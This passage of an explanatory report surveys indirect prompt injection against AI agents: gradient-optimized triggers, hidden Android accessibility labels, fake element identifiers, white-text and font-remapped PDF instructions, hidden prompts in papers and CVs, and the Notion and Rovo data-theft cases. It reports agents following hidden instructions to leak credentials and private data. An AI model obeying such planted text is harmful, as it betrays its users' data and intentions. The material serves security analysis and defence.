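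These rates come from older models and from a setup that favored the attacker, who knew the user's request. When the attacker had to guess the request from the screen, the success rate fell to 34.4% on the desktop tasks and 8.0% on the web tasks.

### Strings optimized against one model

The labels in these attacks contained ordinary English. In *Manipulating LLM Web Agents with Indirect Prompt Injection Attack*, Johnson, Pham and Le (2025) instead used software to search for a string of tokens, called a trigger, that makes a model produce a chosen action. The string doesn't have to make sense to a person.

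Their target was Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, running in a framework called BrowserGym. At each step, BrowserGym gives the model the user's goal, the page's accessibility tree and a list of possible actions. The attacker controls one place in the page, so the prompt consists of the text before that place, the trigger and the text after it. The search looks for the trigger that minimizes

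−Σᵢ log p(target action | beforeᵢ + trigger + afterᵢ)

where each i is a prompt with a different user goal. A lower value means that the model is more likely to produce the attacker's action whatever the user asked for. The search algorithm, greedy coordinate gradient, uses the model's gradients to estimate which token replacements would help most. It tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats.

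Johnson and colleagues built triggers for five real sites, using 25 user goals for each, and tested them on 200 goals per site. On a brewery-tour site, the trigger made the agent click a banner advertisement. On a chess site, it made the agent refuse to continue and accuse the user of cheating, a response the site owner might want. Other triggers made the agent close Google Translate, open a blog and follow a link to Twitter. The lowest success rate on any site was 83%. Many of the failures involved goals with one obvious action, such as clicking a particular logo.

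The researchers tested each of those triggers only on the site they had built it for. They also looked for one that would work on unfamiliar pages, simulating a malicious browser extension that adds a box to login pages to make the agent send the user's credentials elsewhere. They used eight login pages to find the trigger, and on seven of them it made the agent send both the username and password. On eleven new pages, the agent sent both on three and at least one of the two on six. An extension that can rewrite login pages could probably read the password as the agent types it, so the scenario adds little to what such an attacker can already do. The results are more useful as a sign that triggers are much less reliable on pages they were not built for.

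The attacker's greatest difficulty is access to the model. The search for triggers uses gradients, which normally requires a copy of the model's weights, and the triggers did not work on Llama 2 or Mistral 7B. The attacker also has to know how the framework formats actions and, for a click, the element's identifier. Johnson and colleagues conclude that a closed system would be much less susceptible if its model were undisclosed and its action format changed regularly. They did not test such a system, and other researchers have produced triggers that transfer between models by optimizing them against several models at once. Still, if an operator runs a popular open model in an unmodified open framework, attackers can get everything they need to prepare an attack on their own computers.

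### Hidden labels on Android phones

On Android phones, the accessibility tree contains the text on the screen and the descriptions and other metadata that each app supplies. In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) used Samsung phones to test nine carriers of instructions to AI agents. In eight of them, the instruction was to open the phone's settings, find its build number and include it in the answer. The attack counted as successful only if the agent did all of this.

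The researchers used two agent frameworks, MobileRun and Mobile-Use, with two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B. They ran each combination of carrier, model and configuration five times. MobileRun had four configurations, with or without screenshots and with or without a separate planning stage, so most carriers had 20 trials per model. Mobile-Use had one configuration, which included screenshots.

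| Carrier | MobileRun, Gemma | MobileRun, Qwen | Mobile-Use, Gemma | Mobile-Use, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Overlay in the same app | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Overlay from another app | 10 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hidden accessibility metadata | 19 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Web page | 19 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
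| Calendar entry | 14 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Note | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Contact | 17 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Guide that the agent uses for planning | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | Not tested | Not tested |

To test hidden metadata, the researchers wrote an app that displayed harmless text and exposed the instruction only in the accessibility tree. The user asked the agent to summarize the app's content. In MobileRun, the attack succeeded in 95% of trials with Gemma and 65% with Qwen. In Mobile-Use, it succeeded in 80% with Gemma and 40% with Qwen. Qwen took at least one step towards the build number in four of the five Mobile-Use trials, so the 40% understates its susceptibility.

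Visible text in notes and web pages often worked just as well, so hiding an instruction did not in itself make it more effective. The notification, overlay and metadata attacks used similar wording, and of these the metadata attack worked best in MobileRun. But the tasks differed, since a request to summarize an app leads the agent straight to the app's text, while an overlay has to interrupt another task. The instructions in notes, contacts and calendar entries were written to fit their setting. In the grocery list, for example, the build number appeared as the last item.

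Adding screenshots had mixed overall results in MobileRun, even though they let the model discover that the instruction isn't on the screen. With Gemma, screenshots raised the average success rate from 85% to 90% without the planning stage but lowered it from 89% to 62% with it. With Qwen, they lowered the rate from 55% to 43% without planning and from 58% to 51% with it. Most of Gemma's drop came from notifications and overlays, which are visible anyway.

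Across both models, the hidden metadata succeeded in 16 of 20 trials without screenshots and 16 of 20 with them. This makes sense if the model uses the screenshot as extra information about the app and never checks the accessibility tree against it. Deivasigamani and colleagues suggest adding a separate check that compares the two, but they did not test it.

A small test on web agents found a similar result. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on a calendar site. Attacks succeeded in 9 of 104 trials when the model received only the accessibility tree, and in 11 of 105 when it also received a screenshot. The model completed only about a tenth of the harmless tasks in either condition, so these results are weak evidence about capable agents.

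The Android study is also small. Two successes in five trials are compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 85%. The trials covered two open models of moderate size and one manufacturer's phones, and traces of earlier trials may have remained on the devices. A build number is fairly harmless, and a model might be less likely to comply with a request for a password or a payment. The study shows convincingly that hidden metadata can redirect these agents, but its percentages are a poor guide to how often that would happen with another model or phone.

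### False data instead of orders

An attacker can also exploit an agent's list of page elements without giving the agent any instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping page on which the "Buy Now" button has the identifier 3. The attacker posts a product review with text that imitates a list entry for a "Read More" button, also with the identifier 3. When the user asks for a summary of the reviews, the model tries to open the rest of a review by returning a click on element 3. The agent then clicks "Buy Now" and buys the product.

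The model was doing what the user asked, but with a false identifier. The review was visible because the agents' page-reading software removes invisible content. It would just look oddly formatted to a visitor.

Choi and colleagues made this attack work on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and an open-source agent called Nanobrowser, all of which numbered elements in order. Claude in Chrome asked the user to confirm the click but did not show which element it would click. The attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gave elements random identifiers that the attacker could not predict.

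In separate tests on six models, with page data in Nanobrowser's format, the success rate ranged from 33.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100% for GPT-5.2. Even with the wrong punctuation around the identifier or the button, the imitation still worked on GPT-5.2 in 20% to 53% of cases. Ordinary software would reject such an entry because it follows strict rules about where each item starts and ends, but a language model has only learned what those boundaries usually look like.

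Attackers can fake who wrote a message in the same way. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to apply a fix from a discussion page, but only if one of the project's maintainers recommended it. The attacker posts a comment containing text that looks like the end of that comment and the start of another, with a maintainer's name as the author and a malicious command as the fix. This worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. All three asked for approval before running the command, but their explanations attributed the command to the maintainer, so the developer had little reason to refuse. In another version, the attacker faked the agent's record of its own actions, so that the agent appeared to have reviewed code it had never opened.

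Much of what developers have done to stop injected instructions does not stop these attacks. On simulated email, banking, travel and office tasks, an agent running GPT-5.2 without extra defences followed 0.2% of 935 injected instructions, but 49.1% of 108 data injections succeeded. The comparison somewhat favours the newer attack, because the instructions came from a public benchmark that developers have had since 2024, while Choi and colleagues wrote the data injections themselves. Meta's text-oriented filter, Llama Prompt Guard 2, flagged about a third of the instructions but none of the data injections, which contain no suspicious command.

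Random identifiers are the easiest defence to add. In the web-page tests, they reduced the attack success rate to zero unless the attacker guessed the identifier, when it was between 60% and 100%. In the agent tests, adding random codes to field names lowered the rate only from 49.1% to 28.7%. The codes protected individual fields, but an attacker could still add a false transaction to a list the agent was going to total.

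Removing brackets, quotation marks and similar characters from untrusted text also blocked most attacks, but damaged web addresses and file paths. Accuracy on harmless web-page questions fell from at least 97.8% to between 67% and 81%. Only strict tracking of where each piece of data came from stopped every attack, but it reduced the share of harmless tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

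### Blind people need the labels too

An agent working from the accessibility tree may need labels to tell a "Delete" icon from a "Save" icon, so withholding all labels, the simplest defense against malicious ones, could lead it to choose the wrong icon. Liao and colleagues make a similar point about training models to ignore instructions in web pages. Explanations of what a form field is for are a kind of instruction, so a model trained this way might ignore them too.

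AI companies are asking site owners to add more accessibility labels. OpenAI's advice page *Publishers and Developers*, for example, recommends descriptive ARIA labels because ChatGPT Atlas uses the same ones as screen readers. Kulikowski and More say that everything they recommend for agents also improves sites for people. This is plausible when a site's owner wants to describe its buttons accurately.

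In *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO*, the accessibility specialist Adrian Roselli (2025) expects some owners to use ARIA labels for advertising instead, filling them with keywords as they have done for decades with the alternative text of images. He reports having already seen this in some aria-labels. Sighted visitors wouldn't notice, but blind visitors would have to listen to the advertising to find out what a button does, and could hear an injected instruction in the same way.

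Agents could keep the accessibility labels and screen them for instructions, but screening might miss a label like the one in Liao and colleagues' attack, a short sentence that could pass for ordinary help with a form. Comparing labels with the text on the screen would catch some false ones. It would not work for icons and images that have no visible text, which are where blind people need labels most.

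## How can a PDF hide text from its reader but not from software?

A PDF can hide text in labels for screen readers, as a web page can, but most ways of hiding text in a PDF come from how the format draws a page. Each page has a content stream, which is a list of drawing commands called operators. It doesn't need to contain paragraphs or even words. Separate operators select a font and size, set a colour, move to given coordinates, and show a series of character codes. For each code, the viewer looks up a shape, called a glyph, in the font and paints it at the current position.

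Software that extracts text from a PDF collects the codes from the operators that show text, converts them to characters and tries to put them in a sensible order. It can do much of this without working out what the page looks like. Suppose the paper supplier with the hidden sentence sends its price list as a PDF, and an operator sets the colour to white just before that sentence. The buyer sees blank space, but the codes are the same as they would be for black text, so the software can still extract the sentence.

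The order of the codes can also cause extraction errors. In one of Liu and Ming's test files, the page displays six words in two columns, to be read row by row, but the content stream contains the whole left column first. Six of the ten programs that can both display a PDF and extract its text returned the words in the wrong order, although nothing on the page was hidden.

### Text that the viewer does not visibly paint

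A person can read a glyph only if the PDF viewer draws it and it contrasts with its background, is large enough to read, lies within the visible page and has nothing covering it. Whoever creates the PDF can make any of these conditions fail without changing the character codes that software reads. Eleven of Liu and Ming's 25 files hide text this way. The table shows how many of the same ten programs extracted the text without displaying it.

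| Method | Why a person does not see the text | Programs that extracted it, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching colour | The text is white on a white page | 9 |
| Transparent text | The viewer paints it with zero opacity | 10 |
| Tiny type | The font size is close to zero | 10 |
| Near-zero width | Scaling squeezes the letters into a thin line | 10 |
| Zero height | Scaling flattens the letters completely | 9 |
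| Invisible text mode | The viewer neither fills nor outlines the letters | 9 |
| Stencil mode | The viewer uses the letters to limit later drawing and does not paint them | 9 |
| Covered text | A later operator paints an opaque shape over it | 9 |
| Clipped text | It lies outside the area where the viewer may paint | 8 |
| Switched-off layer | It belongs to a layer that the viewer does not display | 6 |
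| Off-page text | Its coordinates lie below the visible page | 3 |

Several of these features have ordinary uses. Scanning software uses the invisible text mode to put searchable words over the picture of a page. Layers let an architect show or hide the plumbing in a building plan.

The programs differ most in how they handle layers and off-page text. Some apply the layer setting when they draw the page but not when they extract its text. Off-page text is more complicated because a PDF page has more than one boundary. The MediaBox is the full sheet, and the CropBox is the part viewers normally display. Murray found that the extraction program pdftotext left out text beyond the MediaBox and text in switched-off layers, while ChatGPT received both. Someone who checks a suspicious file with pdftotext could therefore miss an instruction that reaches the model.

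Tools built only to extract text can return text that PDF viewers don't display. PyPDF and PDFMiner, two Python libraries, returned all eleven kinds of hidden text in Liu and Ming's tests. The problem also occurs when the model runs on the user's own computer. The desktop programs Ollama and LM Studio passed the model the unseen content of 16 and 17 of the 25 files, respectively.

AI companies have begun to remove some of this text. When Liu and Ming sent the files through OpenAI's API, GPT-5.4 repeated text hidden by every method in the table. GPT-5.5 no longer repeated off-page text, tiny type or text of zero height, but still repeated the other eight kinds, including white text. Microsoft's Azure cloud had already filtered out the same three kinds for GPT-5.4. Software can recognise these three from coordinates and sizes alone, but to recognise white or covered text it also has to know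 what else is on the page.

A PDF can also store text outside the content stream. Annotations, such as comments and form fields, are separate objects that the viewer draws on top of the page, and an author can mark them as hidden. Document metadata includes the title, author and keywords, which most viewers show only in a properties window. Many extractors return annotations and metadata through separate functions, so whether the model receives them depends on which functions the agent's developer calls. Liu and Ming tested neither in their 25 files.

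Recent agents still act on text that their users can't see. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes giving Claude and Codex a PDF algebra quiz with five printed questions and asking for complete worked answers. One version also contained a sixth problem that was invisible on the page. Both assistants noticed something peculiar about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway. The hidden problem was harmless, but it changed the agents' work without any suspicious wording, so a text filter would have been unlikely to flag it.

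### Fonts that display one word and store another

An author can alter a PDF's fonts so that the page displays one sentence while software extracts another from the same place, without making any text invisible.

A font links each character code to a glyph. In TrueType, a common font format, the computer finds the glyph by adding an offset to the code:

glyph index = offset + character code

Each offset applies to a range of consecutive codes. If someone changes the offset for the code of "3" so that the sum points to the glyph for "a", the screen displays "a" wherever the file stores "3". A PDF can contain its own fonts and a web page can load them, so the reader doesn't have to install the altered font. The *PDF Mirage* attacks of 2017 used altered fonts of this kind.

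An author can also get the same result by leaving a PDF font's glyphs alone and changing its ToUnicode table, which gives the character that each code stands for. A font can include this table so that people can search and copy text set in unusual fonts. Viewers ignore it when they draw the page, so the reader sees no change. Liu and Ming found that seven of the ten display programs, and all six of the tools they tested only for text extraction, returned the false characters.

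When a font has no ToUnicode table, extractors fall back on glyph names, and if those are missing too, they treat the raw code as the character. Programs apply these fallbacks differently, so they can extract different text from the same PDF if a font is incomplete.

The PDF format also has a close equivalent of the aria-label. An author can attach replacement text, called ActualText, to part of a page for screen readers. In Liu and Ming's example, the page displays "SAFE" and the replacement is "FRAUD". Five of the ten display programs returned the replacement, but none of the six extraction tools did. The extraction tools, which are simpler, were safer here because they ignored ActualText.

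### What did the malicious-font experiments find?

In *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether instructions hidden with altered fonts influence language models. In their first experiment, they hid instructions in PDFs and web pages to make a model bring up a company's slogan or a political viewpoint. They counted an attack as successful if the hidden content appeared in the model's answer.

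The slogan attack succeeded in 70% of trials with PDFs and 47% with web pages, and the political attack succeeded in 63% and 20%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that HTML markup interfered with the instructions, but the experiment doesn't show that markup was the cause. The same is true of Khodayari and colleagues' similar result.

A single copy of the instruction succeeded 10% of the time, and adding more copies raised the success rate to as much as 50%. Position also seemed to matter. The slogan attack succeeded in 40% of trials when the instruction was at the top of the document, 30% in the middle and 20% at the bottom. These rates are all multiples of ten, which suggests about ten trials for each position, so the difference between the top and the middle could be a single trial.

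GPT-4.1 was the most susceptible of the six models, with success rates of 77% for slogans and 80% for political views. The rates were lower for Claude 3 Haiku (50%) and Claude 3 Sonnet (39%). Xiong and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable. The evidence for this is weak because the two Claude models were older than GPT-4.1 and also came from another company, which may have trained them differently.

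In the second experiment, Xiong and colleagues connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a Gmail account through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking models to tools. They assumed that the user had already authorised the model to send email without further confirmation and had mentioned personal information earlier in the chat. The user then uploaded a document with a hidden instruction to email that information to the attacker. The researchers tested each type of information with 60 different chat histories.

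Some of the instructions were direct requests for the information, and others were disguised, for example as a backup. The researchers also tested direct requests in chats where the user had already asked Claude to send a legitimate email.

| Information | Direct request | Direct request after a legitimate email | Disguised request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 50% | 75% | 92% |
| Ages | 67% | 97% | 100% |
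| Phone numbers | 43% | 70% | 90% |
| Locations | 30% | 63% | 87% |
| Social Security numbers | 0% | Usually refused | 20% |
| Credit card numbers | 0% | Usually refused | 30% |

Claude often resisted sending the most sensitive data. After a legitimate email, it sometimes obeyed the instruction in part by sending the attacker a version with the sensitive numbers removed.

The statistical analysis is hard to reconcile with these rates. Xiong and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of success. Each step up in sensitivity, from low to medium to high, cut the odds by about 74%. The regression found no significant effect for the earlier email or the disguised wording, although the table shows much higher success rates with each. The researchers call the wording decisive, which fits the rates but isn't supported by the regression.

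Once software has extracted the instruction, the model receives the same characters it would from white text. The experiment therefore shows more about how Claude 3.7 Sonnet treated instructions in documents than about fonts. The font helps conceal the instruction. Xiong and colleagues tested their altered fonts with 60 antivirus programs and none flagged them, probably because such programs look mainly for harmful code.

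### Instructions to reviewers and recruiters

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) applies the same font technique to scientific papers, so that a person sees something like a copyright notice while a model reviewing the paper reads an instruction addressed to it. Authors who have actually hidden instructions in their papers have mostly used simpler methods.

Some researchers who review papers for journals and conferences have a language model write or draft the review. Authors can exploit this by hiding a request for praise in their papers. Murray describes how such requests, many in white text, turned up in preprints on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers, often before formal review. Murray also found more preprints with hidden prompts, including one that appeared to be under review for a computational linguistics conference, and notified the editors. The organisers of ICML 2025, a large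 machine-learning conference, found similar text in papers they had already accepted.

In one preprint, the authors hid text to detect reviewers who had used a model, rather than to get a better score. They asked any AI reviewer to include a particular two-word phrase in the review and not to mention the request. The trap works only if the reviewer doesn't notice the phrase, and it gives weak evidence if a person might plausibly write the same phrase.

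Job applicants have a similar incentive. News outlets reported in 2023 that some were adding white text to their CVs to influence automatic screening. Murray found numerous CVs with hidden prompts, nearly all of them requests for the model to recommend the candidate. One, a request for a story about the cartoon characters Shrek and Donkey, was apparently a prank or a protest.

Murray also found hidden prompts in theses and a book chapter. One thesis contained an instruction to replace every word with "cheater", presumably to spoil an AI-written summary. In August 2026, *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) reported that a US court filing had contained white-on-white text.

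These discoveries show that people try the trick, but not that it has got anyone a job or a publication, because a hidden prompt in an accepted paper may not have influenced the decision. Unlike the typical attacker, authors and applicants put their names on the file, so they risk their reputations if someone selects all the text and sees the hidden prompt.

### How much does hidden text change an AI-written review?

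The best-known figure is an acceptance rate of up to 100%, reported for very simple hidden prompts in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025). Keuper had a wide range of models review papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, and analysed 1,000 of the reviews. But many of the models already recommended accepting more than 95% of papers without the hidden prompts.

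The effect of a hidden prompt is the difference it makes:

effect = acceptance rate with the prompt − acceptance rate without it

If a model accepts 95% of papers without a hidden prompt, adding one can raise the acceptance rate by at most five percentage points, even if the model always obeys it. A 100% acceptance rate with the prompt could therefore mean that the prompt has complete control over the review or almost none.

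A small test in *Publish to Perish* (2025) ran into this problem. The researchers took two papers that ICLR had rejected, added a hidden prompt that real authors had used, and had GPT-4o review each paper five times. The average ratings were 8.7 and 8, but GPT-4o also gave very high ratings without the prompt, so the researchers could not attribute the ratings to the hidden text. The prompt also asked the model not to mention any negatives, but GPT-4o listed weaknesses anyway.

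This test used only two papers and one model, so it can't rule out a substantial effect elsewhere, and other researchers have found one. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) summarises an earlier experiment in which hidden instructions in PDFs inflated ratings and moved them further from human judgements. According to *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), injected content can control AI-written reviews almost entirely, with agreement rates of up to 90%.

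*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts* also reports an informal test of hidden prompts on a model that had explicit instructions to write a negative review or critical comments. The hidden text did not change the output. This suggests that the reviewer's own instructions matter a good deal. Someone who asks for a general assessment will probably get a favourable one with or without an injection, while someone who asks for a list of flaws may be harder to mislead.

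These studies support the claim that hidden text can raise a review's score, but they don't reliably estimate how often it changes a decision. A better test would use papers with known flaws and a reviewing prompt that leads the model to reject a realistic share of them, so that hidden text could change some of the decisions. It would also use current models, since all of these results date from 2025 or earlier.

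Even a successful injection changes only the model's draft review. Its effect on the decision on the paper depends on how much the human reviewer rewrites, what the other reviewers recommend and whether the editor notices that one review is unusually positive.

### From a hidden instruction to stolen documents

An agent connected to a company's files can do more damage than one that writes a review. Schneier on Security's *Abusing Notion’s AI Agent for Data Theft* (2025) describes an attack on the agent in Notion, a program for notes and shared documents, in which the attacker gives the victim a PDF with white text telling the agent to collect confidential data and send it out. The post explains the danger with Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to content from strangers and a way to send information elsewhere.

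The security firm PromptArmor found the same combination in Rovo, an AI assistant from the software company Atlassian. Rovo can search Jira, where teams track work as tickets, and Confluence, where they keep shared documents. *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a user who finds a document called "Backlog Guide" online, uploads it and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. The document contains a concealed instruction, but PromptArmor doesn't say whether it is a PDF.

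Rovo starts the task normally by searching Jira and Confluence. It then follows the hidden instruction, adding what it has found to the end of a web address on the attacker's server and opening that address without asking for approval. The server logs every address requested, so the attacker can read the tickets and documents in the log. A user who returns to the chat later sees suggested changes to the tickets and no sign of the theft.

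Turning off Rovo's web search didn't stop the attack. PromptArmor explains that the setting removes the ability to search but leaves the tool that opens search results. The underlying weakness is that Rovo is allowed to open addresses it composes itself, so it can put private data in them. PromptArmor notes that Rovo also displays images from web addresses in its answers, another known way to leak data, but PromptArmor did not demonstrate a complete attack of that kind on Rovo.

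PromptArmor calls this a "zero-click" attack. The Hacker News (2026) disputes the label because the user has to give Rovo the file and make a request. The narrower claim that nobody has to approve the data transfer matters more to a company. The attacker could reach only what the user could see, but Rovo is designed to search all of that.

PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Two days later, Atlassian thanked the firm and assigned a case number. PromptArmor followed up in June and July, heard nothing more, and published on 5 August, saying that Rovo was still vulnerable. The post *Can Rovo Be Tricked by Malicious Files?* on Atlassian's community forum says it can't, partly because Rovo filters and scans uploaded files before their contents reach the model. PromptArmor's demonstration is direct evidence against that claim.

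Atlassian did fix a related flaw on 8 July. Varonis, another security firm, had found that an attacker could put instructions for Rovo in a link, and that a signed-in user would start the theft by clicking it. Neither firm's account makes clear whether the July fix also affected instructions in files. The Hacker News found no update to PromptArmor's report by 8 August. It also found no evidence in either account that anyone had used these attacks against a real organisation.

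Rovo is on by default in Atlassian's paid plans. Administrators can turn it off for particular apps, but on a site with several Jira apps, Rovo's search and chat remain available as long as any of them has it enabled.

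## When do SVG files and image metadata reach the model?

SVG files, a common format for logos, icons and charts on the web, are easier to read in a text editor than PDFs. An SVG file describes a picture in XML, a tag-based language that looks much like HTML. *Socratic Chart* (2025) contrasts this with formats that store a grid of pixels. An SVG lists shapes such as rectangles and circles, each with its coordinates and colours. Software can therefore treat it as a picture or as text, and an agent may receive either.

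Photographs and screenshots are usually JPEG or PNG files, which store pixels. Many also contain text in metadata fields for details such as the date, the photographer and a caption. An instruction in an SVG's code or a photo's metadata can influence an agent only if a program extracts it and passes it to the model.

### One drawing, three routes

Suppose the paper supplier publishes its price as a small SVG sign:

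```xml
<svg width="200" height="100">
  <!-- Colours checked in May -->
  <title>Paper price</title>
  <desc>A yellow sign with a price</desc>
  <metadata>Drawing number 17</metadata>
  <rect width="200" height="100" fill="yellow"/>
  <text x="20" y="55">4 euros a ream</text>
  <text x="20" y="900">Last year: 5 euros</text>
</svg>
```

The example omits the declaration that a standalone SVG file needs to identify its format. The sign is 200 units wide and 100 high, and a person sees "4 euros a ream" on a yellow background. Last year's price is 900 units from the top, below the bottom edge, so a person doesn't see it. The comment is a note for whoever edits the file. The title, desc and metadata elements describe the drawing but don't add anything to it.

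An agent can receive the sign as source text, as pixels or as part of a web page. The table shows what the agent receives by each route when the developer has pasted the SVG code directly into the page's HTML.

| Text in the file | Source text | Pixels | Web page: DOM | Web page: accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Title | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, as the drawing's name |
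| Desc | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, as its description |
| Metadata | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| This year's price | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Last year's price, off the canvas | Yes | No | Yes | Usually |

A coding agent that opens the file to change the colour takes the first route and reads all six pieces of text. If its software strips the tags first, the comment normally disappears, but the other five run together with nothing to show which one appeared in the picture.

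In the second route, a program renders the SVG and gives the model the result as a PNG or a screenshot, so the model receives only the visible drawing. The SVG's author could still include text too faint for people to notice, which is one of several attacks that work through pixels.

The third route depends on how the developer adds the drawing to the page. If the developer pastes the SVG code into the page, the title and desc elements work much like button labels, and an ARIA label can override them. If the developer marks the whole drawing as a single image, the browser normally leaves the two prices out of the accessibility tree but keeps the name and description. Visitors who hover over the sign may see the title as a tooltip.

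More often, developers load the SVG from a separate file with an ordinary HTML image element. The page's DOM then contains only the file's address and any alternative text, and none of the six pieces in the table. Khodayari and colleagues also found injected instructions in alternative text, but that text belongs to the page, not the SVG. An agent that downloads the file from its address takes the first route.

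Visible text can also be missing from the source. Designers often convert lettering to outlines so that it looks the same on computers without the font. The picture still shows the words, but the source contains only the coordinates of curves. A model that reads the source will probably miss those words, which could include details such as a price.

### Text stored beside the pixels

JPEG and PNG files can contain several kinds of metadata, and one photo may have more than one of them.

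| Kind | Typical source | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| EXIF | Cameras and phones | Time, location, exposure, camera model, and free-text fields for a description or comment |
| IPTC | News agencies and photo archives | Caption, headline, keywords, photographer and credit |
| XMP | Editing software | Any of the above, plus rights and editing history, written in XML |
| PNG text fields | Many programs | Pairs of a keyword and a text, such as a title, author or comment |

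All four can hold sentences. Some image-generation programs save the picture's prompt in PNG text fields, so harmless metadata can look a lot like an instruction to an AI.

Image files consist of labelled blocks. To display a photo, a decoder finds the blocks with compressed pixels, reconstructs the picture and skips the captions and comments. A few metadata fields affect the display, such as the camera's orientation, but they hold numbers and have no room for a sentence.

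A vision model then receives the decoded picture in small squares. Claude's squares are 28 by 28 pixels, according to Anthropic's *Vision*, and many OpenAI models use squares of 32 by 32. The squares include a caption only if it is drawn in the picture.

### What do AI companies accept?

Anthropic states that Claude does not parse or receive metadata from images. OpenAI states that its models don't process an image's metadata or original file name, and repeats this for ChatGPT in its *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ*. The limitations listed in Google's *Image understanding* include nothing about metadata. Anthropic and OpenAI are describing their own products, but their statements fit how image decoders work, and there is no obvious reason to doubt them.

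Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't list SVG as an accepted image format. Anthropic accepts JPEG, PNG, GIF and WebP, and OpenAI's API accepts the same four except for animated GIFs. Google accepts PNG, JPEG, WebP, and the phone formats HEIC and HEIF. An SVG therefore has to be converted to pixels before it can be sent as an image, and the conversion removes any text in the file that isn't drawn.

The companies also accept documents, which they handle differently. OpenAI accepts XML, HTML and code files, but according to its *File inputs*, the API extracts only their text. According to Google's *Document understanding*, Gemini processes documents other than PDFs as normal text, without charts or formatting. A developer who submits an SVG as an XML document would therefore give the model the file's title, description and other text that isn't drawn, but not the picture.

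The model may receive this text with no sign that it came from a file. In *Responses API now has expanded file input types*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer reports that attached text seemed to be added to the user's message without a file name. The developer points out that this would pose a different injection risk from a clearly marked attachment. This is one person's test, and OpenAI can change the service at any time. If the observation is right, a sentence in an SVG's desc element could look like part of the user's request, which is the confusion that Ye and colleagues measured with their probes.

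A service may also read file types that are missing from its published list of supported types. In *Undocumented Behavior*, a thread on Google's forum, a developer describes sending Gemini 2.5 Flash a Word document and a compiled program, neither of which was on the list. The model answered questions about the document and returned part of the program. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model by now, but an operator who needs to keep a format out should test whether the service reads it, or block those files before they reach the AI company.

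### Programs that do read metadata

Even when a model's image input gives it only pixels, other programs may pass it the metadata as text. Suppose the supplier sends the firm a product photo with a sentence addressed to AI assistants in the caption field. The firm's asset-management system copies the caption into a searchable database. When the agent later searches for pictures of paper, the system returns the database record, and the model reads the supplier's sentence without receiving the photo.

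A search index could deliver the caption in the same way, as could a captioning system that gives the model the existing caption to help it write a better one. An agent might also run a metadata tool to tell the user when a photo was taken, and the tool may print every field along with the date.

*Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) considers investigators who use AI to examine a suspect's devices. Their software routinely extracts metadata, which the suspect could easily have written. The paper classes an instruction in EXIF metadata as visible to the model if the software extracts EXIF as text, and as unreachable if the software passes on only image data. In both cases, an examiner who views the pictures without opening their metadata would miss the instruction.

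EXIF fields can also contain false data, such as a location that contradicts the scene in the photo. If the location looks plausible by itself, an examiner may have no reason to question it. A model that receives both the field and the picture could detect the conflict, but it could also rely on the wrong one without reporting it.

File names can reach the model in a similar way. OpenAI's image input ignores them, but an agent that lists a folder's contents reads every name in it.

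Agents that run code can read everything in a file, including parts that belong to no metadata standard. In *Infecting Generative AI With Viruses* (2025), researchers added a harmless antivirus test string to the end of a JPEG. The picture still opened normally, and chatbots that could run Python recovered the string from the uploaded file.

The upload had therefore preserved data that a vision model would not receive. The researchers asked the chatbots for the string, so this was not prompt injection. For an injection, the agent would have to open the file for some other reason, print the hidden text in the process and then follow it. The first two steps seem quite likely when a user asks an agent to find out why an image won't load.

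### Code in an image is a different attack

Security specialists distrust SVG files because they can contain scripts, a risk that has little to do with language models. A browser may run these scripts when a user opens the file directly or a developer pastes its code into a page. A malicious script might steal the user's login session. Browsers block scripts in an SVG that a page loads with an ordinary image element.

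A script targets the browser, which runs it whether or not an AI is involved. The browser treats an injected instruction as ordinary text, and the instruction has no effect until a model reads it. A file can contain both, and a script can write an instruction into the page, but removing every script from an SVG leaves the text in its title and desc elements.

Image metadata has the same two kinds of attack. In February 2026, researchers at the security company Kaspersky found a flaw in ExifTool, a widely used program for reading and editing metadata. A crafted image could make the program run commands on a Mac, according to Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-3102*. According to CyberMaterial, the fault was in how ExifTool handled file creation dates, and its developers fixed it the same month. The flaw affects versions up to 13.49.

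That attack doesn't involve a language model. But an agent might also get a photo's caption through a program like ExifTool, and updating the program doesn't prevent that, because it is meant to return captions.

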